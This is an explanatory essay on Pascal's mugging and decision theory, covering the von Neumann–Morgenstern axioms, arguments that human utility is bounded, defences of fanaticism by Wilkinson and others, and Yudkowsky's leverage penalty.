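# Bounded Utility, Pascal's Mugging, and Whether People Have Utility Functions

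## Pascal's mugging and what a utility function is

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum of money, promising something enormous in return or threatening something enormous if refused. The victim does not believe him but cannot completely rule out the claim. If the stakes are large enough, the victim should pay according to the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, yet almost nobody thinks one should. People now use the case to ask whether there is a limit to how much any outcome can matter to someone, and whether people's preferences are orderly enough for the standard rule to apply to them.

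### The mugging in its two versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* introduced the case and its name. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from "outside the Matrix" (he claims our world is a computer simulation) to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows build a tower of exponents, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 7,625,597,484,987. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

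Such numbers are troublesome because they have short descriptions. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies it. The mugger's story is longer than it sounds, since the program has to specify a simulated universe and an operator outside it who can intervene. If that takes a million bits, the probability is about 10^(−301,030). But a tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and the mugger can name it, or a far larger number, by adding a few symbols, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

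A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might cause the deaths just as easily as prevent them, and another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. Let d be the amount by which refusing, rather than paying, raises the probability that the people die. Someone who values every life equally should pay whenever d × 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are worth more than five dollars, which is true for any positive d that isn't almost inconceivably small.

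Yudkowsky was thinking of an artificial intelligence that actually calculated such probabilities. A person would laugh the mugger off, but tiny differences between remote possibilities would override everything else in the machine's calculations. Yudkowsky offered no solution. He considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but doubted the idea because the same penalty would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop. He was surer that he shouldn't pay than of any reason why: "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars".

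Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retold the story as a dialogue, with Blaise Pascal as the victim and a promise in place of the threat. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, offers to come back tomorrow with double the contents of Pascal's wallet, then ten times the contents. Pascal declines but concedes a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man is honest, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still declines. He doubts that the mugger has that much money, so he thinks he is much less likely to see the 20,000 livres than the 100 offered earlier.

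So the mugger offers happiness instead of money. He claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of it, and he asks Pascal how probable it is that he has these powers and would keep any promise he made that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^(−16). The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the two men call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would therefore be an even trade, since its expected value is 10^16 × 10^(−16) = 1 Util. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which have an expected value of 10^18 × 10^(−16) = 100 Utils. Subtracting the 1 Util in the wallet leaves an expected surplus of 99 Utils. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

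If Pascal makes a mistake, it may be that he assigns a single probability to every promise, however large. When the mugger was offering livres, Pascal lowered the probability as the promise grew. This objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, because the argument from program length gives a reason to think that the probability cannot fall fast enough to offset the growing promise. Bostrom's version shows more clearly what the victim has to value. Pascal says that his utility is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he believes in neither risk aversion nor discounting the future. The mugger replies that his offer could work even if Pascal were risk-averse and discounted the future.

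### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that one should wager on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents the argument as a table of four outcomes. Wagering for God has infinite utility if God exists, and the other three outcomes have finite utility. If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞ × p plus a finite amount, which is infinite for any p above zero, however small. Wagering against God has a finite expected utility.

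Many critics of Pascal's wager object to its infinite reward. Some deny that infinite utility makes sense, or that a human being could appreciate an infinite reward more than finitely. Others add rival gods who each offer an infinite reward, which makes it easy to argue that the rewards cancel, since all infinities are the same size in this arithmetic. These objections don't apply to the mugger, who tells Pascal in Bostrom's dialogue, "My powers are strictly finite." When rewards are finite, a slightly better chance of 10^18 days is worth more than a slightly worse one. The mugging leads to the wager's conclusion through ordinary arithmetic, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute the probabilities, the utilities or the rule that combines them.

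### Gambles and expected utility

A gamble is an option with two or more possible outcomes, each with a probability. The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The gamble's expected value is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1, so an agent that cares only about average winnings accepts it.

Most people do not value money, or anything else, at a flat rate, so decision theorists replace the dollars with utilities. A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a gamble with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

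EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and u counts as an agent's utility function if the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

The numbers in a utility function come from choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer a holiday in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, and one in Cardiff to either. To measure how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam, you consider a gamble that sends you to Cardiff with probability q and otherwise to Amsterdam, and adjust q until you are indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at q = 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That makes it 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and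 Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Nothing so far shows that an agent must have a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the classic argument in 1944. They assumed nothing about numbers in the agent's head, only four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. You can rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach the age of sixty.
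- Transitivity: if the agent prefers B to A and C to B, it prefers C to A. If Bangkok beats Amsterdam and Cardiff beats Bangkok, Cardiff beats Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. However bad death is, you would cross a street, at a minute risk of it, to pick up a $10 bill.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. If you prefer tea to coffee, you prefer a coin flip between tea and cake to a coin flip between coffee and cake.

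The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four if and only if it has a utility function in the sense just defined, and that this function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

The proof is easiest to follow when one outcome is best and another worst. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any outcome x and some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Let that p be the utility of x. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching best-or-worst gamble. The result reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best outcome equals the expected utility of the original gamble. An agent that prefers a larger chance of the best outcome therefore prefers gambles with higher expected utility.

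The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that an outcome of infinite value violates continuity. In Pascal's wager, salvation is infinitely good, so any chance of it outweighs a finite good, and no gamble between salvation and something worse can be exactly as good as that finite good. The mugger's offer, by contrast, has two outcomes, each of finite value, and violates no axiom. The theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Extending the theory to cases such as the St Petersburg gamble, in which a prize doubles with every toss until a coin lands heads, requires further assumptions, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage.

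The axioms also do not settle what the agent should want. They assign no value to lives or happy days, and they do not require two lives to be worth twice as much as one. They do not show that a utility function exists in the mind, either. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* says only that an agent that meets the conditions "can be represented as" having numerical desires. Some philosophers think the numbers measure something psychological, such as strength of desire, and others regard them as a convenient summary of the preferences. On either view, an agent whose preferences violate one of the axioms has no utility function in this sense.

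### Preference utility and welfare utility

In an older sense, "utility" means how well a person's life goes for them, whether that consists of happiness, the satisfaction of desires, or something else. Utilitarians want to add this quantity up across people. It differs from a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and much confusion about the mugging comes from conflating the two.

A preference utility function covers everything the agent cares about. If you would give up a year of your own happiness to save a stranger, doing so raises your preference utility but lowers your welfare. The function also doesn't show how strong your preferences are compared with other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that you and I might rank every gamble over the three cities identically, even though Cardiff is a dream come true for me and only the least bad option for you. The theorem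 doesn't supply a common scale for our two functions, so adding them together is meaningless until someone chooses one.

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal shifts from one sense of utility to the other. Happy days measure welfare, and 1,000 of them plausibly contain 1,000 times the happiness of one. But the mugger also needs Pascal to be willing to trade one sure happy day for any chance better than 1 in 1,000 of getting 1,000 days, and to accept correspondingly smaller chances of larger numbers of days. This second claim is about preferences between gambles, and a person can reject it while accepting the first. A utilitarian who wants to maximise the expected total of everyone's welfare deliberately combines the two senses, so for that person utility is unbounded if the number of possible happy lives is.

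### What a bound is

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite numbers, and unbounded otherwise. Changing the unit or the zero point cannot turn one kind into the other, so the difference lies in the preferences themselves. Every utility function over a finite list of outcomes is bounded, because the list has a best and a worst outcome. Whether a utility function is bounded is a substantive question only when outcomes can keep getting better or worse without end, as they can with days of life or numbers of people.

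Let n be a number of extra happy days. The simplest unbounded function is Pascal's own, the straight line u(n) = n. A curve that flattens out may still be unbounded. One example is u(n) = log₂(1 + n), on which each doubling of the days adds roughly the same amount. Keeping the wallet is worth u(1) = 1, so at odds of one in 10 quadrillion the mugger must promise about 2^(10^16) days before Pascal should pay. That number has about three quadrillion digits and is far more than the straight line requires, but a tower of five threes is larger still.

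Now suppose u(n) = n/(n + 10,000). This function reaches one half at 10,000 days, about 27 years, and approaches 1 but never reaches it. Keeping the wallet has utility u(1) = 1/10,001. The expected utility of paying is less than the probability that the mugger delivers, so Pascal should refuse whenever that probability is below one in 10,001, whatever number the mugger names. A probability of one in 10 quadrillion is far below that threshold.

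We can state the same contrast without assigning numbers to utility. Suppose you would rather keep your wallet than lose it. If your utility function has no upper limit, then for every probability above zero, you would give up the wallet for that chance of a good enough prize. Philosophers call the willingness to trade away any sure good in this way, however great, "fanaticism". If your utility function has an upper limit, some probabilities are so small that no prize would persuade you. An upper limit protects you against Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward, but resisting Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, also requires a lower limit.

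One response to the mugging is that human utility is bounded, so below some probability no promise or threat justifies even a small certain loss. Those who think utility is unbounded can instead dispute the probabilities, reject the rule that multiplies them by utilities, or accept that one should pay the mugger. The remaining response is that people have no utility function, bounded or unbounded, because their preferences only partly satisfy the axioms.

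## The case that human utility is bounded

Alex Mennen, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in 2017 that people's refusal to pay the mugger is evidence about their utility functions. In his view, people refuse because their utility functions are already bounded, so they don't need to impose a bound to escape the mugging.

### The Linear Utility Hypothesis

Discussions of the mugging often assume that saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives matters 3↑↑↑↑3 times as much as saving one. Mennen named the underlying assumption the Linear Utility Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, which is about lives and experiences rather than money, adding a person with certain experiences to the universe changes its value by the same amount whatever else the universe contains. If a planet where people and animals live for a while before dying out is worth 1 unit, n copies of it are worth n units.

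The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not support the linear utility hypothesis. Some of Mennen's readers instead defended it on the grounds that events far away that will never affect you cannot change how good something is here. In a follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Mennen replied that this mostly restates the hypothesis in more appealing words, and he offered a counterexample. Alice and Bob are in danger, and you can save only one of them. You then learn that a copy of Alice is safely on her way to a distant planet. Mennen would count that as a reason to save Bob, because Bob stands to lose his only life, while Alice will have either one life or two. Someone could object that the Alice in danger cares about herself and not about her copy. Mennen doubts that this makes sense when two copies have exactly the same thoughts, since neither can express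 a preference about itself that the other does not share.

### Gambling with a civilisation

Mennen's main counterexample to the Linear Utility Hypothesis doesn't involve a mugger. Humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. He thought almost everyone would choose the sure civilisation and call the gamble reckless. But according to the hypothesis, the gamble is ten times better, because the expected number of people is 0.1 × 10^102 = 10^101.

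Many of the usual replies to the mugger fail here because the probabilities are ordinary. You can doubt a stranger's story or ignore a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, but nobody ignores a 10% chance. The leverage penalty doesn't help either. It divides the probability of a claim that you alone can affect n people by about n, and Mennen also argues against it.

If extinction has a utility of 0 and the smaller civilisation has a utility of 1, anyone who prefers the smaller civilisation for certain must give the larger one a utility below 10, even though it contains a hundred times as many people. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the future could be, also measures value by comparing gambles with certain outcomes. It counts an ideal future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the ideal future and near-term extinction is better than the other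 future for certain.

A utility below 10 rules out a linear utility function, but it does not prove that utility is bounded. The function log₂(1 + n) is unbounded, and it gives the two civilisations utilities of about 332 and 339. The gamble's expected utility is about 34, so someone with this function would also choose the sure civilisation.

One commenter objected that the example ignores how bad extinction is. If extinction has a utility of −X and utility is otherwise linear, the gamble is worth 10^101 − 0.9X, which is less than 10^100 whenever X exceeds 10^101. Mennen replied that any fixed penalty becomes negligible once the populations are large enough. If X is 2 × 10^101, for instance, a 10% chance of 10^202 people is again about ten times better than 10^200 people for certain. The commenter then claimed that no finite number of happy lives would justify a 90% risk of extinction. If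 the penalty is finite, that claim requires an upper bound on utility, because otherwise some future would be good enough to justify the risk. If the penalty is infinite, it violates the continuity axiom. Either way, the claim is inconsistent with the Linear Utility Hypothesis.

Another commenter suspected that people misread large exponents, treating 10^100 and 10^102 as if they were 100 and 102. Mennen agreed that insensitivity to scale is often a bias, but he still could not accept that he should run a 90% risk of destroying everything for a hundredfold increase in population after humanity had "already" won "pretty decisively". The gamble still looks reckless to him when the prize is described without exponents, as "a hundred times as many people". The commenter was tentatively willing to take it but expected to be in a minority. Neither had survey evidence of how common each reaction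 is. People also dispute whether careful reflection should overrule such reactions.

Mennen also gave an example about a single life. You can live normally for n more years, or live one more normal year and then relive it n times, losing your memory of it before each repetition. He expected nearly everyone to choose the normal life, even people who think next year will be better than their average future year. If the value of a life were the sum of the values of its years, those people should choose the repetition. They refuse because they care how their experiences fit together over time. This is a reason to doubt that each year adds value independently of the others, but lives might still keep getting better without limit as they become longer and more varied.

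### From refusing the mugger to a bound

Mennen argues for the stronger conclusion by treating the mugging itself as an experiment. The mugger asks a person for something whose value they know well, such as $5, and makes a claim they find absurdly unlikely. The mugger then raises the stakes until someone with linear utility would pay. People still refuse, and they keep refusing however much further the stakes rise.

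Mennen then translates "my utility function is unbounded" into a claim about choices: whenever you prefer an outcome A to an outcome B, then for any probability p above zero, there is some outcome C important enough that you would accept B instead of A for a probability p of controlling whether C happens. Because a utility function only describes such choices, someone who claims to have an unbounded one but would refuse the mugger however high the stakes is contradicting themselves.

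The bound follows from a short calculation. Let a be the utility of keeping the $5 and b the utility of losing it. Suppose that at some probability p you would refuse whatever good outcome C the mugger promised. Then for every C,

p × u(C) + (1 − p) × b ≤ a

and therefore

u(C) ≤ b + (a − b)/p.

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so your utility can't exceed it. Bostrom's Pascal has 1 Util in his wallet. If he were someone who would refuse every promise at odds of 10^(−16), no outcome could be more than 10^16 Utils better for him than losing the wallet.

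Another version of Mennen's test also covers threats, such as the one Yudkowsky's mugger makes. You can keep the $5 and face a chance p of something terrible, or lose it and have the same chance of something wonderful. If for some p you would keep the $5 no matter how terrible or wonderful those outcomes were, your best and worst possible utilities differ by at most (a − b)(1 − p)/p.

Nobody can refuse infinitely many muggers, and any finite number of refusals is consistent with an unbounded utility function that grows slowly enough. The argument therefore depends on how people expect to respond to offers they have not heard yet. Someone with a slowly growing unbounded function would want to know exactly how large the mugger's number was, because a larger one might change their answer. Most people soon stop caring how large the number is, which is better evidence for a bound than any single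 refusal.

Zvi Mowshowitz explained the refusal differently in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*. He would refuse the mugger as a matter of policy, because people who are known to pay attract more muggers. He points out that robbers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over their money to a man with a gun. He would pay if the mugger tore open the sky, since nobody would go to that much trouble to cheat him out of five dollars.

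Mennen answered that nobody would discover that you were willing to pay, and that a person worried about exploitation could compromise by paying only a few muggers or only small amounts. Besides, someone who valued 3↑↑↑3 lives 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one life would keep paying even after more frauds came, because a tiny chance that one of the muggers was honest would outweigh all the losses. Mowshowitz maintained that his policy also affects what people who reason like him do in other worlds, so its benefits could be just as vast. That may work for someone who accepts his decision theory, but it probably doesn't explain why an ordinary person refuses. A mugging that nobody would ever hear about is a useful test because fear of attracting other muggers gives little reason to refuse it, while a bound on utility gives as much reason as before.

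Some readers concluded instead that people should pay the mugger. In his follow-up, Mennen replied that the Linear Utility Hypothesis does not imply this, and that his earlier treatment had compared only a few possibilities. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you and one of them meets an honest mugger. Paying looks right until you consider a likelier world with as many copies and only fraudulent muggers, where the policy of paying loses five dollars an enormous number of times. Paying looks right again if you imagine (3↑↑↑3)² copies, of whom 3↑↑↑3 meet honest muggers. The next possibility reverses the conclusion again, and Mennen compares this to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. If he is right, linear utility does not determine whether a person should pay.

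### Why a bound allows concern for thousands of lives

A bound might seem to imply indifference to large numbers of people, but it need not do so at the scale of ordinary charity. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Let the utility of saving N lives be

u(N) = N/(N + k), with k = 10^10.

This is the curve used earlier for happy days, now with its halfway point at 10 billion lives.

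| Lives saved | Utility | How many times better it is to save ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000001 | 9.99999 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 9.99 |
| 1 billion | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 trillion | 0.99 | 1.009 |

A person with this function should be willing to give up almost exactly ten times as much to save 10,000 lives as to save 1,000, and Mennen thinks that is about the right ratio. Any other ratio would put a sharp bend in the curve at a few thousand lives. We can tell there isn't one, because a few thousand more people elsewhere on the planet would not change how we felt about the choice. The same reasoning does not extend to 10^100 lives, which could take us far along the curve.

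Theories that do not add up the value of separate lives follow a similar pattern. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many such theories rank our options in nearly the same way as an additive theory when enough people exist whom our choices cannot affect. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, is one of them. Suppose M people exist with an average welfare of m, and you add n people with a welfare of w. The average changes by n(w − m)/(M + n). When M is much larger than n, that is close to n(w − m)/M, so adding twice as many people changes the average by nearly twice as much.

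### How low the bound has to be

The same function shows how much a bound protects against the mugger. Suppose $5 given to a good charity buys a thousandth of a life. With k = 10^10, the $5 has a utility of about 0.001/10^10, or 10^(−13). As with the happy days, this is also the threshold probability, so anyone who thinks the mugger's chance of delivering is below 10^(−13) should refuse him, whatever he promises.

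Now let k = 10^30. The function is still bounded by 1, but the $5 has a utility of only 10^(−33), and the threshold falls with it. If you believe the mugger with probability 10^(−15), that probability is now far above the threshold. He only has to promise to save a little over a trillion lives, because a 10^(−15) chance of saving 10^12 lives is worth a thousandth of a life in expectation, which is what the $5 would buy elsewhere. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes the general point that a very high cap can still produce verdicts that seem fanatical.

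The threshold in this example is roughly 0.001/k, so the k you need in order to refuse depends on how incredible the mugger is. Mennen once illustrated a reasonable level of doubt with a probability of 10^(−15), based on a chance of about 10^(−12) that the mugger would tear a hole in the sky and a 1 in 1,000 chance that he was telling the truth if he did. To refuse such a mugger however many lives he promises to save, you need a k below 10^12. This is demanding, because saving a trillion lives would then achieve at least half of all the value that saving lives could ever have. Even a k of 10^10 doesn't stop every mugger. You should still pay one whom you believe with probability 10^(−12) if he promises to save more than about 1.1 billion people.

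The threshold also depends on what the function counts. Suppose N is the number of happy lives in the whole universe, rather than the number you save, and M such lives already exist. The threshold is then about 0.001/(M + k). If M is 10^30, choosing k = 10^10 gives hardly more protection than choosing k = 10^30. The existing lives account for most of the available utility, which limits what the mugger can add, but they reduce the value of your $5 even more sharply.

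### Introspection and other explanations of the refusal

The 2025 blog post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reaches the same conclusion as Mennen by introspection. When its author tries to imagine an ideal world, each further improvement seems to matter less, whether it adds happy people or makes one person happier. By contrast, if you cared only about the number of paperclips, each new batch would matter as much as the last. The author also cites a proof that unbounded utility leads to a sure loss over an infinite series of bets, but later says the introspection should probably have come first.

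This evidence does not depend on strangers or tiny probabilities, so it avoids the worry that people refuse the mugger only because he sounds like a fraud. However, one reader who found the reasoning sensible wondered whether their own similar intuition came only from people getting used to pleasures. If so, utility might be unbounded, particularly in the negative direction. There may also be better outcomes than people can imagine. And the feeling that further improvements matter less is about outcomes taken as certain, whereas a utility function has to describe choices between gambles.

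Another reader argued that a bound low enough to affect practical decisions looks like insensitivity to scale, while one so high that it needs arrow notation makes no practical difference. The author placed the bound above any future that humanity can realistically hope for, though "not wildly higher". If such a future could hold 10^30 lives, and value rises steadily up to that number, this bound would not protect you from a mugger whom you believe with probability 10^(−15).

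People might also refuse because of how they treat risk. The philosophy paper *Should longtermists recommend hastening* describes a person for whom every extra unit of some good, such as a year of healthy life, adds the same amount of utility. Most people would accept this person choosing 30 units for certain over a 50% chance of 100 units, although the gamble has the higher expected utility. Risk-sensitive theories of choice permit this while keeping utility linear. On such a theory, somebody could choose the sure civilisation of 10^100 people and still think that the larger one was a hundred times better. A reader of the 2025 post similarly suggested that you might value saving a billion lives for certain 1,000 times as much as saving a million, yet give almost no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the billion.

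Mennen's calculation rules out both possibilities because it assumes that the person weighs every utility by its probability. This assumption has to hold for all of the person's choices, not just those involving muggers. If a single utility function fits the other choices, refusing the mugger at every stake proves that the function is bounded. If none fits, the person can still refuse every time, but has no utility function that could be bounded.

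## Ways to keep utility unbounded

Many people who refuse to pay the mugger still deny that their utility has an upper limit. If Mennen's calculation is right, they must agree to pay once the mugger promises enough, believe him less as his promises grow, or stop multiplying utility by probability when the probability is tiny.

### Loving life without limit

Yudkowsky defended unbounded utility in a parenthetical remark in his essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that people with unbounded utility can be led into a sure loss over an infinite series of bets. Yudkowsky replied, "The utility function is not up for grabs." He regards a decision theory as a tool for getting what you want, so if the theory conflicts with what you want, you should replace the theory. To him, adopting a bound to rescue the theory is like deciding to prefer $1,000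 to $1,000,000 because your favourite way of reasoning usually wins you the smaller sum.

What Yudkowsky wants is life "without limit or upper bound". As evidence he compared two gambles, in which N can be any finite number and a googolplex is 10^(10^100):

- an 80.0001% chance of living N years
- an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years

He would never prefer the N years, however large N is, and he thought this proved that his utility was unbounded. A reader found a bounded function that fits the same preference. It assigns 0 to death now, 99 to a googolplex years, and 101 to living forever, with longer finite lives approaching 100 without reaching it. The chance of N years is always worth less than 80.0001, while the other gamble is worth about 80.8. The preference shows only that he ranks immortality well above any finite life.

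Another reader repaired the example by replacing eternal life with a longer finite one. For every N, there must now be a larger M such that an 80% chance of M years plus a 0.0001% chance of a googolplex years beats an 80.0001% chance of N years. No bounded utility function has this property. As N grows, the expected utility of the N-year gamble approaches 0.800001 times the function's upper limit. The alternative's expected utility stays below that value by at least a fixed amount, however large M is, because the last 0.0001% chance yields only a googolplex years.

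A person with unbounded utility has to accept much stranger trades too, such as giving up an 80% chance of living 3↑↑↑3 years for a one in 3↑↑↑3 chance of some longer finite life. When a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he would do this, he hesitated, but he suspected that refusing would make his preferences inconsistent and that on reflection he would accept. The reader then proposed that Yudkowsky bet all his present and future wealth against one dollar that the universe permits an infinite amount of computation. If it does, the extra dollar might slightly improve his chance of living forever. Yudkowsky declined, partly because he didn't trust human reasoning, including his own, about tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. By Mennen's test, a refusal like this is evidence of bounded utility, unless distrust of one's own reasoning fully explains it.

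Total utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, have a different motive. They hold the Linear Utility Hypothesis as a moral principle, which doesn't require any special feelings about enormous numbers. Yudkowsky, who suspects he is an average utilitarian, objected that with a bounded function he would at some point prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3↑↑↑3 units. He called that preference "simply stupid".

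### Accepting fanaticism

Anyone who maximises the expected value of an unbounded utility function is a fanatic. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that this is the right way to make moral choices. His example, Dyson's Wager, is a choice between two charities. You can give $2,000 to one that will buy bednets and certainly save one person from malaria, or to one that researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Your donation might have only a one in 10^100 chance of making the difference.

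Since some people doubt that infinite value makes sense, Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism requires only that some finite prize be large enough. Ranking gambles by their expected value leads to fanaticism in this sense. But people who find fanaticism absurd will take that as a reason to reject expected value, so Wilkinson looks for weaker premises. One of his arguments, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, uses a chain of gambles:

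1. Save one life for certain.
2. Save 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999, and otherwise nobody.
3. Save 10^(10^10) lives with probability 0.999999², and otherwise nobody.
4. Continue in the same way, multiplying the probability by 0.999999 each time and vastly increasing the number of lives.

Each gamble seems better than the one before it, because it would save vastly more people with only a slightly lower probability of success. After about 13.8 million steps, the probability of saving anyone has fallen to one in a million, and further steps can make it as low as you like. If every gamble is better than the one before it and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. The result would be the same if the chain began with a billion lives.

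Besides transitivity, the argument needs a premise that Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs. There must be some fixed number below 1, such as 0.999999, by which you can always multiply the probability of a prize and make up for the reduction with a large enough increase in the prize. The premise is weaker than expected value theory because it leaves open how large the increase has to be.

With a bounded utility function, the chain of trades stops early. If the utility of saving N lives is N/(N + 10^10), saving one life for certain has a utility of about 10^(−10). The second gamble has an expected utility of about 0.5, and the third about 0.999998. The fourth cannot exceed 0.999997, however many lives it might save. A person with this function would accept the first two trades and refuse the third. Wilkinson admits that refusing has "no obvious problems" apart from its clash with intuition.

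One of Wilkinson's readers objected that Minimal Trade-Offs is less minimal than it sounds, because the same proportion has to work for every prize. A weaker principle would require only that for each gamble there is some reduction in probability, however slight, that a larger prize would make up for. A bounded utility function can satisfy this, because no prize's utility reaches the limit, but the acceptable reductions get smaller as the prizes approach it. Wilkinson replied that the probabilities might then run 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, never falling below one half. Such a chain would not lead to fanaticism. The argument therefore depends on accepting the same proportional reduction no matter how much you already stand to gain.

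Wilkinson doesn't trust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Neglecting a 1% chance is plainly a mistake, but someone who avoids it could still refuse to sacrifice a life for a chance of one in 10^100. And if our intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, we can't much trust the later steps of Wilkinson's chain either.

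Fanatics can argue from the independence axiom instead of relying on those intuitions. Suppose that you would swap any sure prize for a 99% chance of some much larger one. By independence, you would also swap any smaller chance of the first prize, even one in a billion, for 99% of that chance at the larger one. Repeating the swap leads to fanaticism, and the only intuition it requires is that you should give up a certainty for something nearly certain and much better. Someone with a bounded utility function has to refuse that swap when the sure prize is good enough, which is much less comfortable than refusing a gamble with a tiny chance of winning.

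*The Lifespan Dilemma*, which Yudkowsky based on an argument by Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, describes a similar chain about a single life. You have an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within an hour. For a penny, you can multiply your chance of survival by 0.999999 and live ten to the power of that many years instead. Further offers on the same terms are free. After about 2.3 billion of them, you have a one in 10^1000 chance of surviving for a number of years equal to a power tower of about 2.3 billion tens. You can then pay another penny to get your original gamble back.

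Anyone who accepts all of this has paid two pennies to end up where they started. A consistent fanatic keeps the last gamble, and someone with a bounded utility function stops somewhere along the way. Yudkowsky found neither choice easy to accept, and wrote that the dilemma "actually confuses me". A commenter advised him to refuse some step arbitrarily, since the feelings that make each offer attractive need not come from a single utility function.

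Some people defend maximizing expected value because it gives good results in the long run. The philosopher Bradley Monton replies in *How to Avoid Maximising Expected Utility* (2019) that a person lives only once, and not long enough to take a one in 10^100 chance often enough for it to succeed. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about your own life, but argues that morality is concerned with how the whole world goes, and that so many people make choices that even fanatical choices should eventually succeed.

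Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines a world where they don't. Every fifty years, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads brings humanity bliss until the end of the universe, with a thousand googolplex happy planets, while tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. The coin is so biased that even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of a single heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the expected value is enormous. So do the inhabitants of every other planet Satan visits, and their universe will almost certainly contain no joy. A policy of refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best there. Wilkinson notes that the real world may contain infinitely many people making choices, which would help his argument, but then the case for fanaticism depends on how large the universe is.

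Philosophers have not settled the matter. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be maintained in full generality. Barrett (2024), in *In Defense of Moderation*, replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism are a problem only for the less plausible moderate views. Wilkinson himself relies more on other arguments, including one about distant events that nobody can affect.

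Wilkinson told readers of his paper that he would accept Pascal's wager as a moral choice but hoped to avoid paying the mugger. He guessed that a richer account of interactions with agents who are trying to get something out of you might justify refusing, but he had no concrete proposal. A fanatic also has a better use for the five dollars if another project offers a slightly larger chance of an equally vast benefit. Even with both points, the fanatic is still willing to give up a great deal for a tiny chance of a vast benefit.

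### Doubting the mugger in proportion to the stakes

Yudkowsky hoped to refuse the mugger and still value each life equally. His 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle* discusses what he called a leverage penalty. If one person in a world of n people can decide what happens to all the others, and all you know is that you are one of the n, the chance that you are that person is 1/n. So when a mugger tells you that n lives depend on your five dollars, you should divide the probability that he is telling the truth by about n.

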